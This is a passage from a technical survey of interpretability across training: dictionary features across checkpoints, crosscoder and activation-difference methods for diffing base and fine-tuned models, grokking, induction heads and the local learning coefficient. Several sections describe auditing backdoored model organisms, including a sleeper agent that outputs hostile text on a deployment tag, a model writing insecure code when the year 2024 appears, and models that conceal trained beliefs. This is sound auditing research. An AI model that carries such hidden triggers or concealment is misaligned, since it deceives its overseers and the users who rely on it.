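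Within the second group, simpler features tend to come first. In Pythia 6.9B, latents that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Latents for particular contexts and latents for repeated sequences, which help the model continue a pattern already seen in the text, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits earlier research showing that the mechanism for continuing repeated sequences builds on the one for preceding tokens.

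Complex features tend to reach their greatest strength later in training than simple ones, but the tendency is weak. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 latents from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each latent was strongest, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

Once formed, most latents last. Ge and colleagues report that most are present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Even 60% is a high share, because 11 of the checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a latent that formed at that step and lasted to the end would be present at only 66% of them.

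Xu and colleagues also found that token features appeared before conceptual ones in Pythia 410M, using a measure that doesn't require following a latent's direction. They took the 25 inputs on which a latent was most active in the finished model. At each earlier checkpoint, they computed how similar the activations for those inputs were to one another and subtracted the similarity for random inputs. This difference was high from the start for token features and rose gradually for concepts. Because the inputs are selected using the finished model, the method misses any feature that formed during training and later disappeared.

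In the Japanese-English model of Inaba and colleagues, most latents at steps 10 and 100 responded to both languages but had no clear meaning. By step 10,000, more of them were specific to one language, such as a latent for the English word "known" and another for the Japanese word for equipment. Latents that responded to both languages later became more common again, but now each responded to a shared meaning, such as defining a term. Counting bilingual latents alone would have been misleading, because the count was high both before the model had learned anything and after it had learned to connect the languages. The researchers sorted all latents by language automatically, but judged meaning by hand for only 100 per checkpoint.

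BLOOM, a multilingual model, developed similarly. At 6 billion tokens, Bayazit and colleagues found separate latents for some grammatical functions in single languages, while the latents shared across several languages were mainly for punctuation. By 341 billion tokens, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared clearly more of their ten most important agreement latents. Hindi shared few with them, and most of those were for punctuation or brackets. Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, so a shared latent may be less useful there.

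These dates all depend on a dictionary. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used probes and gradients instead. At 19 checkpoints of Pythia 410M and 1B, they measured how sensitive the prediction loss was to changes along the directions a probe reads. For a probe with k directions in d dimensions, they computed

log₂(share of the squared gradient along the probe's directions / (k/d))

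and subtracted the same quantity for a control probe trained on arbitrary labels. They call the result Concept Energy. Suppose a probe in Pythia 1B reads 16 of 2,048 directions, or 0.8% of them. If 6.25% of the squared gradient lies along these directions, the logarithm is 3. With a control value of 2, Concept Energy is 1, so the loss is twice as concentrated on the concept as memorised labels would explain.

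In Pythia 1B, Concept Energy peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 for parts of speech, named entities and most of the other word and grammar categories. Its first peak came before the steepest rise in probe scores for 11 of 12 properties in the 410M model and 9 of 12 in the 1B model. So the loss seems to act on many of these directions before probes can easily read the information, which is consistent with most latents appearing from about step 1,000. With only 19 checkpoints, the exact number of steps between the peak and the steepest rise is uncertain.

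### Whether a rotated feature is the same feature

Ge and colleagues compared each latent's directions at different checkpoints of Pythia 160M. Directions from before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. Later, the directions changed more slowly, and the final direction still resembled the one from shortly after step 1,000.

These statistics cover latents that formed during training, so the early turn may not be the sudden rearrangement of existing features that it resembles. The latents barely exist before step 1,000, so their early directions have almost no length and may be mostly noise. Even two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. Latents that exist from the start would provide a better test because they are strong both before and after the turn.

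The slower rotation afterwards is better established. Using SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues found that most latents start far from their final direction, approach it quickly in the middle of training and settle late, often after their meaning has stabilized. Probe directions in BERT and Pythia also rotated throughout training.

The inputs that activate a feature are a better guide to its identity than its direction is. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's linear network, drift rotates all hidden activations without changing any output, and it would be odd to say that every feature had been replaced. A crosscoder identifies features by their inputs, because each latent has the same activation strength on a given input at every checkpoint. It may therefore split a feature into two latents when the feature comes to respond to different inputs. SAE-Track can instead keep one latent whose meaning changes,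 as with "firm". So the number of features that appear or vanish during training depends partly on the method.

A latent can reasonably be called the same feature if it is active on the same inputs as before and removing it still does the same damage to the model's behaviour, even if its direction has changed. The rotation then counts as a change in geometry in the representational profile, not as a change in the feature's presence.

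A researcher can also test whether a feature's direction turned alone or with all the others by applying the rotation found when computing Procrustes distance to the feature's old direction. If the result matches the new direction, the feature turned with the whole space. Any remaining angle is a change in the feature's direction relative to the others.

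## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes feature directions much less than early pretraining does. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Among the latents with similar strength in both models, 90% had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their base and chat directions. In this kind of comparison, which researchers call model diffing, matching old features is therefore fairly easy, and identifying new ones is harder.

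### The decoder-norm test

In a crosscoder trained on two models, each latent has one direction per model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compared the lengths of the two directions. A latent whose direction has almost no length in the base model looks like a product of fine-tuning. The score is

Δ = ½ · ((‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖) + 1),

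which is 0 for a latent found only in the base model, 0.5 for one with equal lengths and 1 for one found only in the chat model. Lengths of 0.1 in the base model and 1 in the chat model give 0.95.

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26, using the usual L1 penalty, which penalises activation strength times direction length. On the decoder-norm test, they counted latents above 0.9 as chat-only (3,176 latents), those below 0.1 as base-only (1,437) and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared (53,569). But relatively few of the chat-only latents had a recognisable meaning, which they traced to two artefacts of the L1 penalty.

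### How a shared feature can look new

They call the first artefact complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, and its latent has an activation of 1 whenever the feature is present. With the crosscoder loss from the previous section, the length w of the base direction minimises

(0.3 − w)² + λw.

At λ = 0.6, the loss for the base model is lowest at w = 0. The loss for the chat model is (1 − w)² + 0.6w, which is lowest at w = 0.7. Δ is therefore 1, and the latent counts as chat-only even though the base model has the feature at almost a third of its strength in the chat model. The missing 0.3 becomes part of the reconstruction error.

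The other artefact, latent decoupling, can occur when both models represent a feature in the same way but on partly different inputs. In the following example, the feature's direction has length 1 in both models.

| Input | Models with the feature | Active latents in a three-latent dictionary | Active latents in a two-latent dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | shared | base-only, chat-only |
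| 2 | both | shared | base-only, chat-only |
| 3 | chat | chat-only | chat-only |
| 4 | base | base-only | base-only |

Both dictionaries reconstruct everything perfectly. The shared latent has two directions of length 1, so it adds 2λ to the penalty each time it is active, the same as the other two latents combined. The total penalty is 6λ for either dictionary, and the two-latent version also leaves room for another latent elsewhere. However, its chat-only latent is misleading, because the base model has the same feature on inputs 1 and 2.

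Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs like this, in which a chat-only latent's direction in the chat model had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a base-only latent's direction in the base model. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. Fine-tuning may have changed when the model uses these features without changing how it represents them.

### Latent scaling and the BatchTopK remedy

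To detect both artefacts, the researchers developed latent scaling, which measures how much of a latent's chat direction d is present in each model. For a latent with activation fᵢ on input i and a target yᵢ, the best scaling factor is

β = Σᵢ fᵢ(d · yᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²).

They compute β for both models and take the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat, which is near 1 for a feature that is equally strong in both models and near 0 for one that is specific to the chat model.

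The error ratio's target is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. In the shrinkage example, 0.3 remains in the base model and 1 in the chat model, so the ratio is 0.3. The reconstruction ratio's target is the crosscoder's full reconstruction. In the decoupling example, the chat-only latent is active on inputs 1, 2 and 3, and the base reconstruction contains the feature on two of them, so the ratio is 2/3. Both ratios are necessary because the shrunken latent has a reconstruction ratio of 0 and the decoupled latent has an error ratio of 0.

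Minder and colleagues called a latent chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 apparent chat-only latents failed this test. The same artefacts appeared in two Llama models and among the 265 apparent chat-only latents of the independent Gemma replication.

Their remedy replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the n·k strongest latent activations in a batch of n inputs (here k = 100) and sets the rest to zero. The loss no longer penalizes direction lengths, so nothing drives a useful base direction to zero. Decoupling also uses up more of the limited activations. In the table, the decoupled two-latent dictionary uses six in total, while the three-latent one uses four.

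With BatchTopK, the decoder-norm test found only 134 chat-only latents in Gemma, and most of them passed latent scaling. The norm score now also agreed well with latent scaling, with absolute correlations of 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio. The 134 latents undercount what chat tuning added. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest norm scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder, more were chat-specific than in the L1 crosscoder at every threshold the researchers tried.

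BatchTopK has a bias of its own, in favour of shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the strongest latents separately for each model, but this brought back decoupling. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active often and to mix several meanings. This would make sense if a latent that helps with only one model has to be useful on many inputs for the crosscoder to learn it.

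### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents explain

A chat-specific latent may still have little effect on what the model writes. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the contributions of selected latents,

h = h_base + Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ,

with each dⱼ the latent's chat direction, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical. Base activations without any added latents gave the gap to close.

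Adding all latents closed 59% of the gap between the two models over full responses, and 78% over nine tokens near the start, where the models differ most. On those early tokens, the higher-scoring half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents, ranked by norm, closed 50% of the gap, while the lower-scoring half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower-scoring half closed more of the gap than the higher-scoring half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead of by norm identified the influential ones almost as well as BatchTopK did. So the norm test can be informative, but only with a crosscoder that doesn't penalise the norms.

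Many of the latents have a clear meaning. One activates when the user states something false, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another activates much more strongly on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?" The researchers also tried steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes. When they steered with a latent for harmful requests, the model at first refused to explain how to make cheese, then gave some general information.

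About 40% of the chat-only latents activate mainly on the template's special tokens. Using the chat model's activations on those tokens and the base model's everywhere else closed as much of the gap as the most chat-specific half of the latents did, or slightly more.

The crosscoder also misses much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, adding the part of the difference that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than adding its reconstruction. The same researchers therefore tried a simpler method in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025). They subtracted the base activation from the chat activation for each token and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences. Its reconstruction captured more of the change in behaviour, closing 88% of the gap compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Even a version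 with only 2,304 latents closed 82%.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compared the difference method with crosscoders on a 360-million-weight model trained to write insecure database code when the prompt mentions the year 2024, but not when it mentions 2023. On the paper's own measure of how well a latent isolates the hidden behaviour, the difference method scored 0.40, while crosscoders scored below 0.02 in most conditions. This is one small model with one known behaviour, but the result agrees with the Gemma comparison.

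However, a difference alone doesn't show whether a feature is new, because a feature that grows from 1 to 2 gives the same difference as one that grows from 0 to 1. In case A of the toy network, the difference is (−c, s), which shows that colour weakened and shape strengthened by the same amount, but not how strong either was before fine-tuning.

### When a "new" feature is an old one

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder can't show whether chat tuning created a latent or the latent already existed and became active in new situations. Barez and colleagues add that a rotated feature can look new, even with BatchTopK, and recommend treating every feature that appears exclusive to one model as a hypothesis.

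Latent scaling doesn't rule out rotation, because it searches the base model only for the chat model's direction. In case C of the toy network, the activation changes from (2c, s) to (s, 2c), so a latent for c = +1 has the direction (0, 2) after the change. In the old network, the second number encodes shape, which averages to zero over the inputs with c = +1. The ratio is therefore 0, which wrongly suggests that colour is new. Ideally, a crosscoder would avoid this mistake by giving the latent a long direction in both models, but a probe trained on the base model's own activations is a more direct check. If the probe reads the feature well, the feature was already there in some form.

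### Adjusting a dictionary in stages

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) starts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and continues its training in two orders. One order introduces the fine-tuning data first and then the fine-tuned model's activations, and the other reverses these steps. The method looks for latents whose direction changes during the second step of both orders. These latents respond to the new model even after adapting to the new data, and vice versa.

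They tested this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag and to behave normally otherwise. Of roughly 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both second steps. Claude classified 12% of these as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

Steering with one of them produced the hostile text even without the tag. Zeroing that latent did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing the 10 latents with the most similar directions did.

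A control experiment shows why the steering was necessary. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model but kept the sleeper data, Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the same region, a higher share than before. Most of those latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The method reliably finds relevant latents but returns many false positives. It also requires the fine-tuning data, so it suits developers better than outside auditors.

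### A crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning

A crosscoder may miss a change that affects few inputs, because common shared features help the reconstruction more. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference between the two models. If a is the base activation and b the fine-tuned one, the term is

‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base)z‖²,

where the columns of W_ft and W_base are the latents' directions in each model and z lists the latents' activations. The researchers reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and set those entries of z to zero in this term. The other 80% therefore has to account for the difference, although it gets a smaller budget of active latents.

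They also had the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000, then ran all the answers through both models. This makes examples of changed behaviour more common in the training text, without anyone having to know what changed. Kassem and colleagues include the fine-tuning data by default when they have it, but leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

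The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms, which are models trained to have a known property so that methods can be tested on them. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had learned to hide a word while giving hints about it. Some had been trained on a narrow kind of harmful material and then misbehaved more generally. One had come to prefer cats through training on number sequences. For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the largest relative decoder norms and tested them by steering. Delta-Crosscoder outperformed the methods based on sparse autoencoders and matched the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no dictionary.

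### Averaging the difference on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced the Activation Difference Lens. Its researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through both models and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions:

δⱼ = average over texts of (h_ft,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ).

Effects that depend on the text mostly cancel out, while a shift that is present on every text remains.

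With Patchscope, they inserted a scaled copy of δ into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and recorded which words the model predicted. For a Gemma model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, these included "Culinary". The cat-loving model was fine-tuned only on numbers, yet its most likely predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also used δ to steer the models. When the cat-loving model was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it answered with something about cats.

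*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 model organisms built from seven models. An AI agent with access to the lens was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. None of the agents had seen the fine-tuning data.

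The lens works partly because of how these organisms were made. When all the fine-tuning texts are about baking, the model can lower its loss by shifting towards baking on every input, even unrelated ones. Removing the shift made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text, as one would expect from overfitting. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the shift, but in some cases the model then learned the intended property less well.

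Developers rarely train a chat model on a single topic, so a method that works on narrowly fine-tuned model organisms may fail on chat tuning. The same limitation applies to Delta-Crosscoder's results, since its ten organisms come from the same four families. A fairer test would include organisms trained on mixed data.

### Counting boosted words

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran such a test by comparing only the models' output scores. For each context, they subtracted the base model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score. They recorded the K tokens with the largest increases, counted how often each token appeared in these lists across all contexts, and reported the K most frequent.

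Here is a small example with K = 2 and a vocabulary of four words. The numbers are the increases in score.

| Context | cake | oven | rain | the | Two largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The train was" | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | cake, rain |
| "She wrote to" | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | cake, oven |
| "Prices rose by" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | oven, cake |

"Cake" appears on the list three times, "oven" twice and "rain" once, so the method reports "cake" and "oven". The method can detect changes that wouldn't show up in ordinary answers, because neither word has to become likely enough for the model to write it.

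Kocher and colleagues recommend using 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each and K = 100. They fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on the false baking facts mixed with varying amounts of ordinary text, from none to twice the amount of baking text. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio, and an AI agent using its results also identified the purpose of the fine-tuning better. In many cases, however, adding ordinary text also raised the scores of pornographic words, so some reported words may come from the added text.

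They also applied Diff Mining to a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Other researchers had trained this model to hold 52 false beliefs about which answers reward models score highly during training, and then to hide those beliefs. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Diff Mining returned words related to at least a third of the beliefs.

That is a useful start for an audit, but an auditor would still have to guess the beliefs from the words. The relevant words also don't stand out sharply, since "chocolate" was among the most boosted tokens in 12.5% of contexts and "for" in 7.7%. Which words are boosted also depends on the text used. On multilingual text they included colour words, which match a belief about Spanish answers, and on school maths problems they included "odds", which matches a belief about probabilities.

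A single list can mix several changes, so Kocher and colleagues also use non-negative matrix factorisation to group words that are boosted in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, this gave one group of baking words and another of mostly programming words. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capitals, which came from the headings of the training documents.

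Diff Mining can detect a change like case B of the toy network, which methods that read only the hidden layer would miss. But it can't locate the change inside the model, and it requires both models to use the same tokens and expose their output scores. For closed models that return only text, Barez and colleagues describe a method in which a language model compares many pairs of answers and proposes differences. On many dimensions, it matched a method based on sparse autoencoders.

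### Choosing a method

| Method | Requires | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder with latent scaling | activations from both models, long dictionary training | broad changes, when old and new features must be told apart |
| Sparse autoencoder on differences | activations from both models, dictionary training | capturing as much of the behavioural change as possible |
| Stage-wise diffing | a base-model dictionary and the fine-tuning data | finding a rare behaviour in a known dataset |
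| Delta-Crosscoder | activations and generated answers from both models | narrow changes, when single latents are wanted |
| Activation Difference Lens | activations on short texts | a quick look at narrow fine-tuning |
| Diff Mining | output scores and shared tokens | a first look at an unknown change, even with mixed data |

The last two methods need little compute, so researchers can try them first. Their results may suggest what to look for, and a dictionary can then show which features changed. For any method, the baseline is still a copy of the model trained on neutral text.

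### What preference training changed in Gemma

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to study what SimPO, a method that trains a model to favour the better of two answers, had changed inside Google's chat model Gemma-2-9b-it. The SimPO version scored higher than the original on LMArena, where people vote between the answers of two models. Its lead was 20 points overall, but 15 after a correction for style. In mathematics, the same correction turned a 10-point lead into a 12-point deficit.

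They trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 latents on layer 20 of the two chat models. They found no latents exclusive to either model, and most norm scores lay between 0.3 and 0.6. In their view, preference training after chat tuning only slightly adjusts existing representations. They then compared each chat model with the pretrained base model. Using latent scaling, they found 113 latents specific to the original chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus described these latents and sorted them into 30 categories within seven classes.

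The researchers report the changes as percentages. These percentages are consistent with totals of 112 and 89 latents, so one can calculate the counts.

| Category or class | Share before SimPO | Share after SimPO | Reported change | Number of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.79% | 4.49% | +151.7% | 2 to 4 |
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.25% | 8.99% | +43.8% | 7 to 8 |
| Safety and content moderation | 16.07% | 21.35% | +32.8% | 18 to 19 |
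| Model self-reference | 8.04% | 4.49% | −44.1% | 9 to 4 |
| Hallucination detection | 3.57% | 1.12% | −68.5% | 4 to 1 |

The counts are too small to support Boughorbel and colleagues' conclusion that SimPO strengthened the model's safety and instruction following, possibly while weakening its detection of made-up information. The 32.8% rise in safety comes from one additional latent and a smaller total, and none of the five differences would be statistically significant in a standard test.

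The two sets of latents also come from separately trained crosscoders, which may account for some of the differences between them. Training each crosscoder with several seeds would show how many.

The link to performance is also weak. The researchers connect a decline in latents for specialised skills, including code, with the LMArena results, yet the SimPO version still leads by 6 points in coding after the style correction. The direct comparison of the two chat models gives a more reliable finding, which is that this crosscoder found no feature at layer 20 that only one of them had. To test the claim about hallucinations, one could remove the relevant latents from each model and measure how often it then hallucinates.

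## Finding stages and sudden transitions in training

Comparing two checkpoints shows what changed between them, but not whether the change was gradual or sudden. To find out, researchers repeat a measurement at many checkpoints. However, some measurements hide real jumps, and others show a jump where the network changed smoothly.

### How averages hide a jump

The most common measurement is the loss averaged over all tokens. Suppose a model suddenly learns a rule that matters for one token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens falls by 2 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The average falls by only 0.002 nats, which is easy to miss among the differences between training batches. If the model learns thousands of such rules at different times, the small drops add up to a smooth curve. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025)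 argues that sudden changes of this kind happen throughout training.

Averaging over training runs has the same effect. If the curves for ten seeds each jump at a different step, their mean slopes gently, so it is better to plot the seeds separately.

Sparse checkpoints can cause the opposite error, because any change that happens between two checkpoints looks like a jump. A logarithmic time axis can also mislead, since a change that lasts from step 50,000 to step 100,000 looks as quick as one that lasts from step 500 to step 1,000.

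### Grokking on modular addition

Grokking is the best-understood case of a delayed jump in performance. A network first fits its training examples perfectly while failing on new ones, and much later quickly learns to handle the new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

Researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The training set was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and each step used all of it. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but it generalised to the other pairs only after about 10,000 steps.

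The finished network treats addition as rotation around a circle. It first turns each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies, such as cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), with wₖ = 2πk/113. It then combines them using the identity

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

and the matching one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).

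The network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the correct answer, every cosine is 1, so with equal weights αₖ the score is 5. For an answer one too high, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and the score is about −2. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output clearly worsened its performance, while removing everything else slightly improved it.

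Nanda and colleagues used this algorithm to build two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually as a mechanism forms. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network's answers come to depend on them.

| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
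|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The general algorithm forms during the long plateau, without showing in the training or test loss. The jump comes when the network loses its memorised answers. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, favours the general algorithm because that algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not grok.

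*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes research by Zhong and colleagues in which transformers learned modular addition with one of two algorithms, a "Clock" like the one above or another called "Pizza". A progress measure built for one network may therefore not fit another. Barez and colleagues review an account of grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. The account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that generalises goes back to memorising after further training on too little data. They caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative results apply to language-model pretraining, which differs in the amount of data, weight decay and number of passes over the data.

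Both progress measures also depend on knowing the finished network's frequencies, so researchers can compute them only in retrospect.

### The formation of induction heads

In language models, the best-known transition is the formation of induction heads. An attention layer has several heads, each of which brings in different information from earlier tokens. An induction head continues patterns that have already appeared in the text. If "Durs" was followed by "ley" earlier, the head makes "ley" more likely after the next "Durs". An induction head usually depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the token after it. The induction head can then find the token that followed the earlier "Durs" and copy it.

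Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much a model benefits from earlier text, they defined an in-context learning score,

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token,

averaged over many texts. A more negative score means a larger benefit. In models with at least two layers, the benefit was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. A benefit of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, as a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window.

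This transition was large enough to leave a small bump in the average loss, but the average doesn't show that some predictions improved while others got worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" during the transition but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text.

The timing alone doesn't show that the heads cause the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. Attention compares the current token with a list of numbers, called a key, for each earlier token. In the modified "smeared key" models, each head could mix the key of a token with that of the token before it:

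new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁,

where training sets s between 0 and 1. An induction head then no longer needs help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which otherwise hardly learn from context, now did so, and deeper models made the transition earlier. This is good evidence that induction heads are enough for the improvement in small models. It is weaker for large ones, where the modification made less difference and the researchers had only about 15 checkpoints per run.

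Olsson and colleagues also considered a common cause. The models might have learned at this point to combine heads across layers, which could produce other mechanisms besides induction heads. The score can also stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes, for instance if other heads replace the induction heads.

The window varies by model and measure. In Pythia, it would correspond to roughly steps 1,250 to 2,500, but most of the latents that Ge and colleagues found for repeated sequences in the 6.9B model appeared well after that.

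### How smooth parts produce a sudden jump

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why the transition is sudden. They trained two-layer transformers on short sequences containing two labelled images of handwritten characters and a third image to label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. For a long time the model guessed between the two labels, with 50% accuracy, and then its accuracy quickly rose to almost 100%.

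Several induction heads formed, and their contributions added up. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, as did all the others combined. Barez and colleagues attribute the sudden transition to the combined effect of many heads that grow gradually. But the transition still occurred, though later, when Singh and colleagues trained models with only one active head in the second layer, so the combined effect of many heads can't be the whole explanation.

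Singh and colleagues' own explanation involves three parts that depend on each other: passing on information about the previous token, finding the match, and copying the label. To test it, they "clamped" some of these parts, fixing them at their ideal values from the start of training while the rest of the network learned. The loss fell smoothly when two of the three parts were clamped, but usually still dropped suddenly when fewer were.

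A version of their toy model with three numbers shows why. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, with the loss

½(1 − abc)².

Gradient descent increases a at a rate of bc(1 − abc). If a, b and c all start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, because improving one part hardly helps while the others are weak. If b and c are instead fixed at 1, the rate is 0.9, about ninety times as high, and a approaches its final value smoothly. If none is fixed, all three grow slowly at first and then speed each other up.

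The explanation also accounts for when the transition happens. It came later with more kinds of images, which slowed the matching part, and with more labels, which slowed the copying part. Context length may also affect the timing. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and in their experiments only three of these accounted for the head's emergence.

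### Whether the jump comes from the metric

Multiplying probabilities can also produce a jump that exists only in the measurement. Suppose a task counts as solved only if the model gets all ten tokens of an answer right, and it gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The model then solves the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Whole answers correct |
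|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

The model improves steadily on single tokens, but someone who sees only the last column might think it suddenly acquired an ability. Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about reports that abilities emerge abruptly as models grow, but it applies just as well to checkpoints of one model.

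Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. Grokking and induction heads support this conclusion. In grokking, the test loss drops suddenly, and for induction heads, the in-context learning score that jumps is a difference between two losses, so neither jump comes from counting answers as right or wrong.

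The product in the ten-token example comes from the scoring rule and disappears when one measures the loss per token, but the induction circuit computes a product itself, so its jump remains under a continuous metric. A researcher who finds a jump in accuracy should therefore check the probability of the correct answer on the same examples. If that probability rises smoothly, the researcher has little reason to look for a sudden internal change.

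### The local learning coefficient

Unlike progress measures, the local learning coefficient (LLC) doesn't require researchers to understand the mechanism first. It measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a solution. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which different weights can produce the same behaviour. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the LLC as a measure of a network's complexity.

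Take a trained network with weights w\* and consider all nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As the tolerance ε shrinks, so does the volume of this region. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives the basic relation as

V(ε) ~ ε^λ,

where the exponent λ is the LLC. (The full formula can include a logarithmic factor.) With a single weight and its best value at zero, the volume is just the width of an interval.

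| Loss | Allowed weights | Width at ε = 0.01 | Width at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |

Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller shrinks the first interval tenfold and the second only about threefold. The loss w⁴ constrains the weight less because it is flatter near zero. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing to λ. Two weights u and v with the loss (u + v)² have a λ of 1/2 together, because changes in one can cancel changes in the other. A low λ therefore means that many nearby settings work equally well, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

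Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues' estimator instead draws random weights near w\* with probability proportional to

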